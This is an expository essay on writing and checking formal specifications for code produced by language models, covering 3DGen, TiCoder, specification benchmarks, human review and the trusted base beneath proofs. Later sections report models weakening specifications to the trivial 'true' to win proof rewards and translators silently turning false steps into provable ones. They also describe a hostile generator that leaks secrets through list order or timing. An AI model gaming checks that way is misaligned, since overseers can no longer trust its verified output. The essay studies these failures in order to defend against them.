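The formula is short, but deciding what counts as public takes most of the work. The list of free times reveals when the clinic is busy, and a login page has to reveal whether a password was right. Noninterference forbids this normal behaviour unless someone lists the disclosures as intended. The public outputs also have to include anything an attacker can measure, such as how long a reply takes.

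### Software without a coherent specification

Mike Dodds doubts that most software has a specification that could be written down. By the time of his December 2024 talk *Proofs in the Wild*, he had spent seven years at Galois working on proofs about parsers, cryptography, protocols and other systems. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues for this view, claiming that outside a few fields no precise and coherent specification is possible, which is stronger than saying that nobody has written one yet.

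The most useful formal specifications, in this account, tend to have five characteristics:

- They use fairly simple mathematics.
- People or tools can reason about the specification instead of the system.
- The system has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens there.
- Designers and users agree that the system should match it.
- It changes little when the system changes.

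Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers (programs that read structured data) and small operating-system kernels fit this description well. They are also the best-known successes of formal verification.

A compiler is correct if the machine code it produces does what the source program says. Stating this precisely requires long definitions of both languages, but people agree on the requirement, and it stays the same when the compiler gets a new optimisation. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues have built a verified C compiler, CompCert. Galois thinks that verifying GCC, a much more widely used C compiler, would be absurdly expensive but not mysterious. By contrast, nobody knows what theorem to prove about the Chrome browser. Its real requirements may be stories about what a user wants to do, which are very hard to express in logic.

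Clients who ask Galois to verify a system usually have too many partial specifications that disagree with each other. One client may offer two slides and another 7,000 pages of requirements. When the system contradicts a specification, the client may say that the difference doesn't matter or that the design changed six months ago. Clients often haven't thought about whether the system should allow some unusual behaviour, and engineers can build a working system without deciding.

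The PDF format is hard to specify, even though it has a well-maintained standard, countless example files and many programs that read it. Users tend to blame the program when a file won't open, so every PDF reader tries to repair files that break the standard. Each does it slightly differently, so two readers can interpret the same file in different ways. In a large collection, Galois could classify some files as malicious and others as closely following the standard, but it couldn't say whether the majority were good or bad.

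Galois spent several years formalising PDF in SafeDocs, a DARPA project. The company worked with the PDF Association, which maintains the standard, and built a new language, DaeDaLus, for the purpose. Galois says the resulting specification neither describes what real PDF readers do nor defines what they should do.

This is strong evidence about PDF, because the people reporting the failure had good reason to want a success. Someone could still write a strict definition and build a reader that rejects every file that doesn't meet it. But that reader would refuse a large share of the files people have, so few of them would use it. PDF lacks agreement, the fourth item on the list, and better proof tools can't supply that.

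Some advocates of secure program synthesis argue that a messaging app like Slack or a game like Angry Birds is a couple of orders of magnitude harder to specify and verify than a cryptographic voting system. It is less clear what such a program should do, and the program usually depends on outside services, such as payments and logging, which would need specifications too. Nobody has measured the difference. The advocates see this difficulty as a reason to work on ordinary software, since there is so much more of it.

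### What a partial specification is worth

A system without a full specification can still have properties worth proving. For a messaging app, one might be that only members of a private channel receive its messages. Browsers are a better test, since Dodds picked them as his hard case. *Featherweight Firefox*, by Bohannon and Pierce, formally specifies a browser's core, including windows, cookies, requests to servers and a small scripting language. It leaves out all security mechanisms so that others can use the model to try different ones.

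In *Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification*, Jang, Tatlock and Lerner built a working browser called QUARK and specified only its central component, so they did not have to define how a web page should look. They proved in Rocq that the component's code meets its specification, and that the specification implies several security properties, including noninterference between tabs, protection of cookies from tampering and disclosure, and a trustworthy address bar.

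Galois accepts much of this. It says that most systems obey some formal specification in their core, but that the specification is less clear outside it. The remaining disagreement is over how much protection the core gives. If von Hippel is right that attackers combine small faults that each look harmless, they will look for those faults outside the core.

### Standards and existing programs

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) orders formal specifications by how much of the intended behaviour they cover. Tests cover the least, followed by assertions that a program checks as it runs, and then the logical contracts of tools such as Dafny. Specifications in small special-purpose languages cover the most, and are complete enough for a tool to generate the code from them.

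3DGen, a Microsoft system, works at that complete end. Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *3DGen*, used it to turn internet standards into parsers for network packets. The standards, called RFCs, are mostly prose and diagrams. The system translates them into 3D, a language for describing data formats, and an existing tool called EverParse compiles the result into C code with a proof that it accepts exactly the packets described. Here is part of the researchers' description of an option in TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic:

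```
typedef struct _MAX_SEG_SIZE {
  UINT8    Length;
  UINT16BE MaxSegSize;
} MAX_SEG_SIZE;
```

The letters BE mean that the more significant byte comes first. If the author forgets them, EverParse produces a verified parser that reads the number's bytes in the wrong order. As an illustration, the code also omits the standard's requirement that `Length` be 4, so it accepts any value.

Writing such descriptions by hand is slow. Engineers at Microsoft took 18 months to write about 5,000 lines covering a set of networking protocols, some of them in the Windows 11 kernel. 3DGen divides the work among three agents, all running GPT-4. One has the RFC, one has the manual for 3D and writes the description, and the third runs the tools and reports errors. The system tests each description on real packets and on packets generated by the SMT solver Z3. It relies on Wireshark, a widely used program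 for analysing network traffic, to decide whether a packet is valid.

In this set-up Wireshark serves as a reference implementation, an existing program whose behaviour defines correct behaviour for the new one. This is convenient, especially when translating old C code into Rust, because the old program produces an output for every input, but its mistakes also become requirements.

3DGen had five attempts at each of 20 formats. For nine formats, at least one description agreed with Wireshark on every test packet. The researchers examined the other 11 and concluded that the labels were wrong, mostly because Wireshark had accepted packets that the RFC rules out. After two researchers corrected the labels by hand, 3DGen had at least one passing description for all 20 formats. This result is weaker than it sounds because the researchers looked for bad labels only where 3DGen had failed, so some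 descriptions may have passed because of bad labels.

It isn't always clear which side was wrong, either. The RFC for GRE, a protocol that carries one kind of packet inside another, requires version number 0. Wireshark also accepts 1, probably because a variant of GRE uses it. The RFC for RTP, which carries audio and video, defines version 2 but doesn't clearly require a parser to reject other versions, a rule the model always added.

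3DGen exposed errors in three of the seven format descriptions that EverParse's developers had written by hand. In two other cases, the generated description agreed with Wireshark but lacked a rule that the handwritten one contained. Fakhoury and colleagues warn against using 3DGen to copy an old tool blindly.

### Existing tests

A test can be a specification for a single input. The newsletter Computer Things gives the example of a test that requires `Max([1, 3, 2])` to return 3. It adds that a test isn't a specification if programmers have to change it whenever they reorganise the code internally, because such a test doesn't correspond to a requirement. Fuzz tests cover more inputs, and the theorems in the study by Anthropic and Theorem came from 239 of them.

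*Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (Regehr, 2026) discusses two programs that coding agents wrote largely by working through large existing test suites. One is JustHTML, a parser for web pages. The agent gave it a poor structure, which no test could detect, and its human author had to guide the agent through a reorganisation. The other, Claude's C Compiler, passed GCC's "torture test suite" and other tests but had 34 serious bugs that made it produce wrong machine code. Regehr says two existing tools that generate random C programs to test compilers would have caught them.

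### Asking the user

Sometimes the only source of a specification is the person who wants the program. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The result could be 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that occurred twice. A model will implement one of these readings without confirming it with the user.

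TiCoder, a system that Lahiri and other researchers first described in 2022, asks first. It works like this:

1. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests.
2. The system runs every test on every candidate.
3. It picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly and asks the user whether the expected result is right.
4. It discards the candidates that disagree with the answer.
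5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it runs out of useful tests or reaches a limit.

A test divides the candidates into those that pass and those that fail, and its score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. With five candidates, a test that two pass and three fail scores 2/3, while a test that all five pass scores 0, because the answer would eliminate either none of them or all of them. If every question divided the candidates in half, five questions would single out one of 32.

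Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, most of them from universities. Each short task came with four faulty programs from GPT-3.5 and a correct one from the benchmark that supplied the task. The programmers had to pick the correct program from those they saw, or answer that none was correct. They were right 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time when it asked them yes-or-no questions about two tests. When it asked them to supply the expected result themselves, they were right 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than without TiCoder.

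One task shows why the third version did worse. The function had to return the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to supply their own answer wrote 3. After a wrong answer like this, TiCoder discards every correct program. In a larger experiment, five rounds of questions raised the share of tasks with correct code by about 46 percentage points on average, but the answers came from a reference solution instead of a person, so they were always correct.

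The approved tests still cover only a few inputs, and they resolve only the ambiguities that make candidate programs behave differently. If every candidate reflects the same misreading of the request, no test distinguishes them and TiCoder cannot generate a useful question.

### Letting a model write the specification

A language model can also draft the general statement. According to Lahiri, postconditions that models wrote for large Java projects caught one in eight of the real bugs in a standard collection. Daikon, an older tool that infers properties from a program's runs, had missed some of these bugs. Daikon can only describe what the program already does, while a model can also use the comments and names in the code to guess what the program was meant to do.

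Measurements of how well models write specifications in 2026 vary widely between studies. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 164 short tasks. For each task, the models were given a prose description and a Python solution and asked to write a specification in Rocq. A specification passed if it compiled, a model could prove that it accepted every correct example (about 756 per task), and no model could prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones.

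| Model | Drafts that compiled | Drafts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.5% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.9% | 1.2% |

The low scores in the last column may mostly reflect the difficulty of the proofs. Experts wrote and reviewed specifications for all 164 tasks, and only 30.5% of those passed the correct examples with the same prover. The best model scored nearly as well. Yang and colleagues stress that a failed proof may reflect a weak prover instead of a bad specification. They conclude that the models mostly understood the tasks but made mistakes in Rocq's syntax. This fits the older models, but 36 of Gemini's drafts failed on syntax and 82 failed later, and nobody knows how many of those 82 were sound. No draft that passed all the correct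 examples failed on the wrong ones, though ten per task is a mild test.

Other checks give very different results. Yang and colleagues report a score of 0.6% on CLEVER, which requires verified code and a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by a human. The newer GPT-5.5 wrote acceptable specifications for more than half of the problems in VeriContest. These figures don't show a trend, because the tasks and models differ as well as the checks. But they all show that a model's draft is often wrong or unproved, even when a single paragraph fully describes the task. A model drafting a specification for the clinic would also have to guess at unwritten rules.

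### Whether properties can be reused

Specifications are hard to write, so reusing them across programs would help. But the advocates who treat S, φ and P as one task think that promises of a library of reusable safety properties are generally misleading. For example, "No customer sees another customer's records" has no precise meaning for a program until someone specifies which data are records and which function displays them.

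3D is a partial counterexample. EverParse's authors proved once, for the building blocks of their parsers, that parsing reverses the process of writing data out:

parse(serialize(v)) = v

The theorem holds for every format built from these blocks. Noninterference is also the same formula for every program once someone has marked the secrets. The description of each format and the list of each program's secrets can't be reused.

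Specifications are also hard to combine. *Why Specifications Don't Compose* notes that beginners expect to build them like programs, out of modules that don't depend on each other's internals. This fails, for example, if a bank ledger's specification says that a balance changes only when the customer deposits or withdraws money. That is true of the ledger alone, but becomes false when the bank adds a module that charges monthly fees. Neither module contains a bug, but someone has to rewrite the ledger's specification because of the new module.

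Reuse works best for the top two rows of the table at the start of this section, since questions about memory and termination apply to every program. For the lower rows, a library can supply the general form of a property, but someone who knows the program still has to fill in the specifics.

### How much freedom to leave the generator

Whoever writes a specification also has to choose how many decisions to leave to the model. Regehr, who builds tools for software developers, thinks the goal should be to leave none. He calls this "zero degrees of freedom" and admits it is an aspiration. In his experience, models can't be relied on to do well at anything that nobody checks. Claude's C Compiler contains elaborate optimisations that hardly speed up the programs it compiles, which he attributes to the tests not measuring speed.

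Regehr's best example is a small component of a compiler that works out, before the program runs, which bits of a result are certain. It must never claim a bit is certain when it isn't, and it should identify as many certain bits as it can. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, the first by claiming nothing and the second by claiming everything. When Regehr gave OpenAI's Codex tools that checked both requirements, it produced better results than he had seen in a real compiler or from his own group's earlier synthesis methods. He had set no limit on length, and some of the code was very long.

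Regehr doesn't know how to automatically measure good structure, needless complexity or a polished interface. He also lists security, because automated tests can miss flaws such as misuse of a cryptographic library.

Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026) disputes the belief that specification documents are simpler than the code they describe. If a specification that leaves no implementation choices open is as long as the program, reviewing it instead of the program saves no work.

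This is true of only some programs. The two postconditions of `Maximum` allow only one result for each array, yet they fit on two lines because they don't describe how to find it. A specification that fixed every result of the booking system would have to specify the wording of every message and the layout of every screen. Some advocates would therefore completely specify the part that handles credit cards and leave the interface to the model, though they concede that an interface can be a security problem too.

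A hostile generator can leak secrets through any choice the specification leaves open, such as the order of the clinic's free appointments or the time taken to produce the list. Requiring ascending order would prevent leaks through the order of the list. Requiring noninterference would also prevent them, while still allowing any order that doesn't depend on anyone's diagnosis.

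## How a specification is checked

A verifier checks a program against its specification, but it cannot check whether the specification is correct, because it has no other description of what the program should do. For example, if a sorting specification requires only that the output be in non-decreasing order, the verifier will accept a program that always returns an empty list. The specification must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

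A specification accepts or rejects pairs of inputs and outputs. It is sound if it accepts every intended pair and complete if it rejects every unintended one. The table shows how four specifications treat three possible outputs for the input 3, 1, 3, of which only 1, 3, 3 is correct.

| Specification | 1, 3, 3 | Empty list | 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-decreasing order | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
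| Non-decreasing order, same elements in any number | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
| Strictly increasing order, same elements the same number of times | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Non-decreasing order, same elements the same number of times | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

The first two specifications are incomplete, the third is unsound, and the fourth is both sound and complete.

People tend to notice an unsound postcondition because every proof attempt fails, even for a correct program. An incomplete postcondition makes the proof easier, so no failure draws attention to it. An overly strict precondition also goes unnoticed. If the precondition for a sorting program says that the list is already sorted, a program that returns its input unchanged will pass, because the specification requires nothing for unsorted lists.

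### Assumptions that contradict each other

The strictest precondition is one that no input satisfies, and a specification with such a precondition is called vacuous. If the header of `Maximum` required the array to be both empty and non-empty, Dafny would accept any body, including one that always returns 7, because no array exists for which the result could be wrong. If the code that calls `Maximum` must also pass the verifier, its proof will fail because it must show that the precondition holds. Unverified calling code does not go through this check.

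Real contradictions are usually harder to spot. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which 51 replaced the correct 45. Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, should have translated this false step into a false statement, but it declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ = 3 and 3² = 9, so the false claim became vacuously true and Lean could prove it. When the step contained the correct number, Kimina declared x to be a real number.

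An SMT solver can check a specification's assumptions by searching for an input that satisfies all of them. Finding one shows that the assumptions don't contradict each other. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead has Verus try to prove that the precondition is always false, and then that the postcondition is always true. Either proof exposes a defect, but a failed attempt doesn't rule one out.

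*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a tool for checking theorems that already have a proof. The tool replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement and reruns the same proof. If the proof still works, it can't have depended on the conclusion, most likely because the assumptions contradict each other.

The faulty sorting specification would pass all of these checks. Its assumptions are satisfiable, and its postcondition excludes some outputs, such as the list 3, 1.

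### Right and wrong examples

Another check is to apply the specification to examples with known answers. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, did this with 581 problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. A model reads the problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, which must then pass four sets of hidden tests. In the researchers' illustration, the task is to find the first position of a number k in a sorted array, counting from 0, or return −1 if k is absent. Each set of tests catches a different mistake:

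- **Valid inputs.** A precondition that requires every element to be larger than the last wrongly rejects 10, 20, 20, 20, 30.
- **Invalid inputs.** A precondition that checks only the array's length wrongly accepts 3, 2, 3.
- **Right outputs.** A postcondition that forgets about absent numbers wrongly rejects −1 for k = 24.
- **Wrong outputs.** A postcondition that allows any position containing k wrongly accepts 3 for k = 20, when the first 20 is at position 1.

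A computer can't always run a specification, because the specification may contain statements about infinitely many values. The system therefore first tries to prove with Verus that the specification accepts or rejects the example. If that fails, the system compiles the specification into Rust code and runs that code.

Wrong examples are harder to collect than right ones. Many of the wrong examples in the benchmark come from "hacks", inputs that competitors designed to break each other's programs that had already passed the official tests.

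Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% if the tests had left out the invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of its failures did not come from misunderstanding the problem. Agarwal and colleagues had Python programs by the same model for 187 problems where its specification was wrong, and 153 of those programs were correct.

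Even a large set of examples can miss faults in a specification. Wang and colleagues examined 13,716 generated Verus files for 762 tasks. Their examples exposed faults in 23.6% of the files that Verus had accepted. Verus could prove the specification equivalent to a reference in only 63.2% of the accepted files that passed the examples.

### Mutated outputs and programs

Most software has no archive of hacks, but a tool can make wrong outputs by altering correct ones. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) did this for Dafny specifications, with up to five altered outputs per test, and scored each specification by the share of altered outputs it rejected. With few exceptions, specifications that people had labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. One weak specification, for a function that counts certain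 substrings, required only that the count not be negative.

This method can penalise a good specification when a task has several correct answers. If the clinic's free appointments can be listed in any order, swapping two of them produces another correct list, and the specification should accept it.

*MutDafny* (2025) presents a tool that checks a specification by making small changes to the program, so it needs no test cases. If Dafny still verifies the changed program, the specification may be missing a requirement. The paper collects 147 kinds of change from earlier tools for six other languages.

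For example, changing `a[k] > m` to `a[k] < m` makes `Maximum` return the smallest element, and Dafny rejects the changed program. If the specification and the invariant left out the requirement that `m` is at least as large as the other elements, Dafny would accept it, which would expose the omission. A person still has to review the changes Dafny accepts, because some are harmless. With `a[k] >= m`, the program returns the same value as before.

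The method can also miss a weak specification. If the postconditions omit a requirement but the invariant includes it, Dafny still rejects the altered program, and the omission goes unnoticed. Small random changes are also unlikely to produce the code a hostile author might write, such as a function that reveals a diagnosis through the order of a list.

*OSVBench* (2025) applies a similar idea to larger programs, using several versions of an operating-system kernel with known bugs planted in them. A model's specification counts as correct only if checking it against these versions reveals the same faults as a reference specification does.

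### Proof of equivalence to a reference

A proof that two specifications are equivalent covers every input. In *Clever*, a model writes a specification for each of 161 short programming tasks and has to prove in Lean that it is equivalent to one written by a person. *Verina* argues that anyone who already has a correct specification has little reason to generate another. The method is therefore more useful for measuring models than for checking specifications of new software.

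Comparing a specification with a reference also relies on the reference being right. CLEVER's annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each reference specification and another 15 reviewing each other's work. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) later audited the benchmark with three coding agents and found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references. The CLEVER team reviewed each finding and accepted them all.

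In 48 of the 80 cases, the annotator had expressed the requirement incorrectly in Lean. In 15 of these, the annotator used "and" instead of "if". For example, a function that finds the largest element of a list could reasonably be specified as "if the list is non-empty, the result is its largest element". With "and", this becomes "the list is non-empty and the result is its largest element", which no function can satisfy for an empty list.

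Another 13 tasks had prose descriptions that allowed a second valid reading. Over several runs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote specifications that the audit counted as valid for 159 of the 161 tasks, but it could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference. The figure of 159 relies on the agent's own judgement, which the researchers inspected. Even so, models' very low original scores on CLEVER are a poor guide to how well current models write specifications.

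Two specifications can also be vacuously equivalent. In CLEVER, specifications are equivalent if any program that meets either one on all inputs also meets the other on all inputs. This condition holds automatically when no program can meet either specification, so two impossible specifications for unrelated tasks would count as equivalent. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring the specifications to agree on each input separately, or requiring a program that meets each of them.

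VerusEval splits the equivalence of two specifications into separate implications, so that a failed proof shows which one may be stricter. In one task, the program must return a shortest list from a collection. Verus accepted a program whose generated specification repeated the sorting mistake: it required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. Given a collection of the lists [1], [2] and [3], this specification would allow the result [9].

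Only 42.3% of the files that Verus accepted passed the checks for vacuity, examples and equivalence without a warning. The share of good specifications may be higher, because a failed equivalence proof doesn't show that two specifications differ. Wang and colleagues also identified 61 suspicious reference specifications and judged 36 of them probably defective. Repairing one of these made it equivalent to 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against it.

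Readers comparing these studies should know that both Verus-SpecGym and VerusEval swap the meanings of "sound" and "complete" given here.

### Translation back into prose

People who can't read Lean or Dafny can judge a prose version of the specification. A model translates the formal specification back into ordinary language, preferably without seeing the original description, and someone compares the translation with that description.

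Translating a formal specification back into prose can expose a missing or altered requirement, but prose often omits details that the formal version needs. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A compact set of real numbers is one that is closed and bounded. The correct Lean version adds the condition that the set isn't empty, because a function on an empty set has no maximum. A version without that condition is false, yet it translates back into exactly the original sentence.

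Swapping two phrases can also make a theorem trivial. For example, a theorem may say that there is a point x such that, for every point y, f(y) ≤ f(x). If it instead says "for every y there is an x", it is true of any function, because x can be y itself. A hurried reader could miss the difference.

Contradictory assumptions are even harder to notice, because each may look right by itself. *Beyond LLM Judge* reports such a case from the DLMF, an online reference on mathematical functions. The theorem's translation back into prose had passed as faithful, but a later review of the proof showed that two of the theorem's assumptions, about the zeros of certain integrals, could not both be true.

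### Language models as judges

A language model can compare a description with a specification at almost no cost. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 (25.7%) that compiled but had failed at least one test. A different model might have done better, because a model that misunderstood the task while writing may repeat the misunderstanding while judging.

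*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) used two judges from different companies and compared them with people. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, translated 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 198 of the translations (87.2%) as well formed, but only 131 (57.7%) also scored at least 9 out of 10 from both judges. Three reviewers who didn't know the judges' verdicts then examined the 67 that only Lean had accepted and, by majority, found 54 unfaithful and 13 faithful.

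One of the unfaithful translations was about a non-empty set of square matrices that contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. The textbook says that such a set must contain the identity matrix, which is true if every matrix in it has an inverse. Lean's mathematics library gives every matrix an "inverse", using the zero matrix when no real inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore satisfies the translation's assumptions but doesn't contain the identity. Anyone who doesn't know this convention would miss the mistake.

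The judges' rejections became much less informative when better models did the translating. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated the same statements in a single attempt, and GPT-5.2 accepted 83.3% of each model's translations. A review by two newer models attributed only 4 of the 54 rejections to translation errors. That review isn't fully independent, because Claude Opus 5.5 judged its own translations. However, in nine cases GPT-5.2 gave different grades to two translations that Lean proved equivalent.

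Zhang and colleagues explain the change with a short calculation. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, f the share of good ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If f and m are both 10% and 30% of the translations are wrong, 79% of the rejections are real errors. If only 1% of the translations are wrong, the figure falls to 8%, even though the judge is equally accurate. People who check the rejections by hand will then spend most of their time on false alarms.

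Judges also tend to give a verdict when they lack the information for one. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) included items with too little context to tell whether the formal version was faithful. GPT-6 Astra identified 28.2% of these cases and Claude Opus 5 only 2.4%. The same problem could easily arise with a specification for a clinic's booking system, because the description may omit many of the clinic's rules.

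### Why a generator may weaken the statement

Any program that meets a specification also meets every weaker version of it, so weakening a specification never makes it harder to find a suitable program. Suppose a model completes a proof for 60% of sorting tasks with the full specification, 90% when the output only has to be in order, and 99% when the postcondition is `true`, which requires nothing. If training rewards every completed proof equally, the model gets the most reward by choosing `true`. It can learn to choose weak specifications without any intention to deceive.

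FaithformBench tests whether systems that translate mathematics into Lean silently correct mistakes in the original. Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from solutions that people had checked and had a language model alter each one to make it false. Other models judged that 97.8% of the alterations had worked. Each system under test translated the original and altered steps, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute the translations. If Lean accepts a proof of a false step's translation, the system has corrected the mistake while translating.

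All four specialised translation systems often silently corrected false steps. Goedel, which handled correct steps best, also corrected false ones most often on the harder problems. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected them much less often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the specialised systems learned to produce provable statements because their training rewarded correct Lean proofs. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare versions of one model with different training, and the specialised models were also much smaller.

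The benchmark can show that a translation is wrong but not that it is right. A system that translated every true step as 0 = 0 and every false step as 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

Feedback from the checker can have a similar effect without any training. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Lean's error messages, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203. The judges accepted 127 of these, up from 45, but the number that compiled and were rejected also rose, from 9 to 76. The messages helped the model write valid Lean but couldn't show when a translation had changed the meaning.

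VerusEval's comparison of systems also shows why the proof rate is a poor target. Systems whose files Verus accepted more often did not consistently write more correct specifications.

For these reasons, it is safer to settle the specification before anyone tries to prove a program correct:

1. A person or a model writes the specification, with no reward for completed proofs.
2. People review it with the help of the checks described above.
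3. The system stores the approved version, together with every definition it uses.
4. The generator writes the program and proof, and the system checks them against the stored version.
5. If the generator finds a fault in the specification, it submits evidence, such as an input for which no output is allowed. A person decides whether to change the specification.

The definitions matter in step 3 because a generator that can change the meaning of "ordered" can change what the specification requires without editing its text. Steps 4 and 5 resemble the rules of Vero, under which agents may prove that a specification can't be satisfied but may not edit it.

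### Whether people can review specifications

This procedure relies heavily on human reviewers. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on 26 short functions. Each programmer saw ten functions, each with a postcondition that a language model had written as a Python assertion, and judged whether the assertion was correct. They correctly identified 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than guessing. Their average confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

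Some errors are easy to miss. For example, a function must report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The assertion compares every pair `i` and `j` for which `i != j`. But `i` and `j` are the numbers themselves, not their positions, so the assertion ignores pairs of equal numbers, even though their difference is zero.

Explanations in ordinary language didn't improve the programmers' accuracy overall. Poor explanations led to worse judgements than accurate explanations did, and made programmers more confident than having no explanation. A fluent but slightly wrong translation of a specification back into prose could therefore do more harm than good.

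A verifier would expose most of the mistakes behind the 49% figure. The study counted an assertion as incorrect if it rejected a right result, and with such an assertion the proof of a correct program would fail. A missing requirement is more dangerous. The programmers also rated how completely each assertion described the function, but Kaufman and colleagues found that these ratings correlated only weakly (0.18) with the number of planted bugs the assertion could detect.

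Reviewers may also approve of a specification without checking it closely. For *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated 70 pairs of code and specification, and gave the system's specifications about the same marks as the reference ones. But the study didn't test whether the students could find errors in a specification.

Experts also have trouble checking specifications. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of human reviewers agreed only 70% to 75% of the time on the translations that GPT-5.2 had rejected. The three reviewers gave the statement about matrices 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. A second person reviewed all of CLEVER's references, but half of them still turned out to be arguably wrong.

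Long specifications make the problem worse. At CLEVER's rate of 40 minutes to write and review each specification, a program with 500 functions would take about 330 hours, or eight working weeks. That estimate may be low, because most of CLEVER's functions are simple. Tools could do part of this work. Many of CLEVER's errors followed a few patterns, which Sosso and colleagues think automatic tests and a model judge could catch before a person reads the specification. People also seem to judge concrete cases well. In the TiCoder study, programmers were much better at picking the correct program when the system asked them yes-or-no questions about particular inputs.

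Another option is to give people less to read. Lahiri argues that one well-chosen class invariant, a property that every function in a module must preserve, can replace hundreds of specifications for single functions. For the booking system, the invariant might be that no doctor has two appointments at the same time. A receptionist could check that sentence. But a function that cancelled every appointment would also preserve the invariant, so the functions that change bookings would still need their own specifications.

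## What a proof leaves uncovered

Even if the clinic's reviewers get the booking system's specification right and a checker accepts the proof, the system can still give wrong results. This is because the proof relies on software and hardware that it doesn't cover, called its trusted base.

| Layer | What the proof assumes | What can happen if the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | It accepts only valid proofs | A faulty program passes, whatever its fault |
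| Translator | The formal version behaves like the program | The proof is about a different program |
| Surrounding code | It respects preconditions and uses results properly | Correct functions run on inputs they were never meant for |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code says | Results are wrong, perhaps on only one kind of processor |
| Runtime and libraries | They manage memory and basic operations correctly | An array overflows, although the proof treats it as unlimited |
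| Operating system | It keeps programs apart and stores data faithfully | Another program changes the data during a run |
| Hardware | Processor and memory behave as their manuals describe | Any step can go wrong, even in correct machine code |

The overflow that affected lean-zip was a failure of the runtime, and Fiat Cryptography's wrong answers for P-256 came from the compiler.

A flaw in the proof checker can do the most damage. If it lets someone prove a false statement, they may be able to get any program accepted, because everything follows from a contradiction. A compiler bug, by contrast, usually affects only programs that combine operations in an unusual way. Proofs about machine code don't depend on a translator or compiler, but they need an accurate model of the processor and its memory.

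### Memory that loses its contents

Nearly every proof about a program assumes that writing to one memory address leaves the others alone. If M is the contents of memory, and a and b are different addresses, then writing the value v to a doesn't affect b:

read(write(M, a, v), b) = read(M, b)

Proofs assume that reading memory doesn't change it, but real memory chips can break this assumption. They store each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every row of cells many times a second. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program that accesses the same row often enough between refreshes can flip bits in neighbouring rows. They caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. In 2015, Google researchers used this effect, called Rowhammer, to take over a Linux computer from an ordinary program by flipping bits in the tables that determine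 which memory each program may use.

Suppose `Maximum` runs on the array 3, 7, 5, and one bit of the first element flips after the loop has passed it, changing 3 to 131. The program returns 7, which is no longer the largest element. The postcondition is false even though the code, the compiler and the proof are all correct.

The proof of an operating-system kernel such as seL4 has the same weakness, because keeping programs apart depends on memory holding the values written to it. A proof could allow for a few flipped bits, but the program would then have to keep spare copies of its data and compare them. People instead rely on error-correcting memory and other defences built into the chips, and researchers have found ways around several of these. An attacker usually has to run code on the same computer, so Rowhammer matters most on shared servers and in browsers, which run code from strangers.

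### The libcrux case

Most failures of verified software have more ordinary causes. Cryspen, which develops verified cryptography, maintains a Rust library called libcrux. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Cryspen advertised the library as formally verified and offering "the highest level of assurance".

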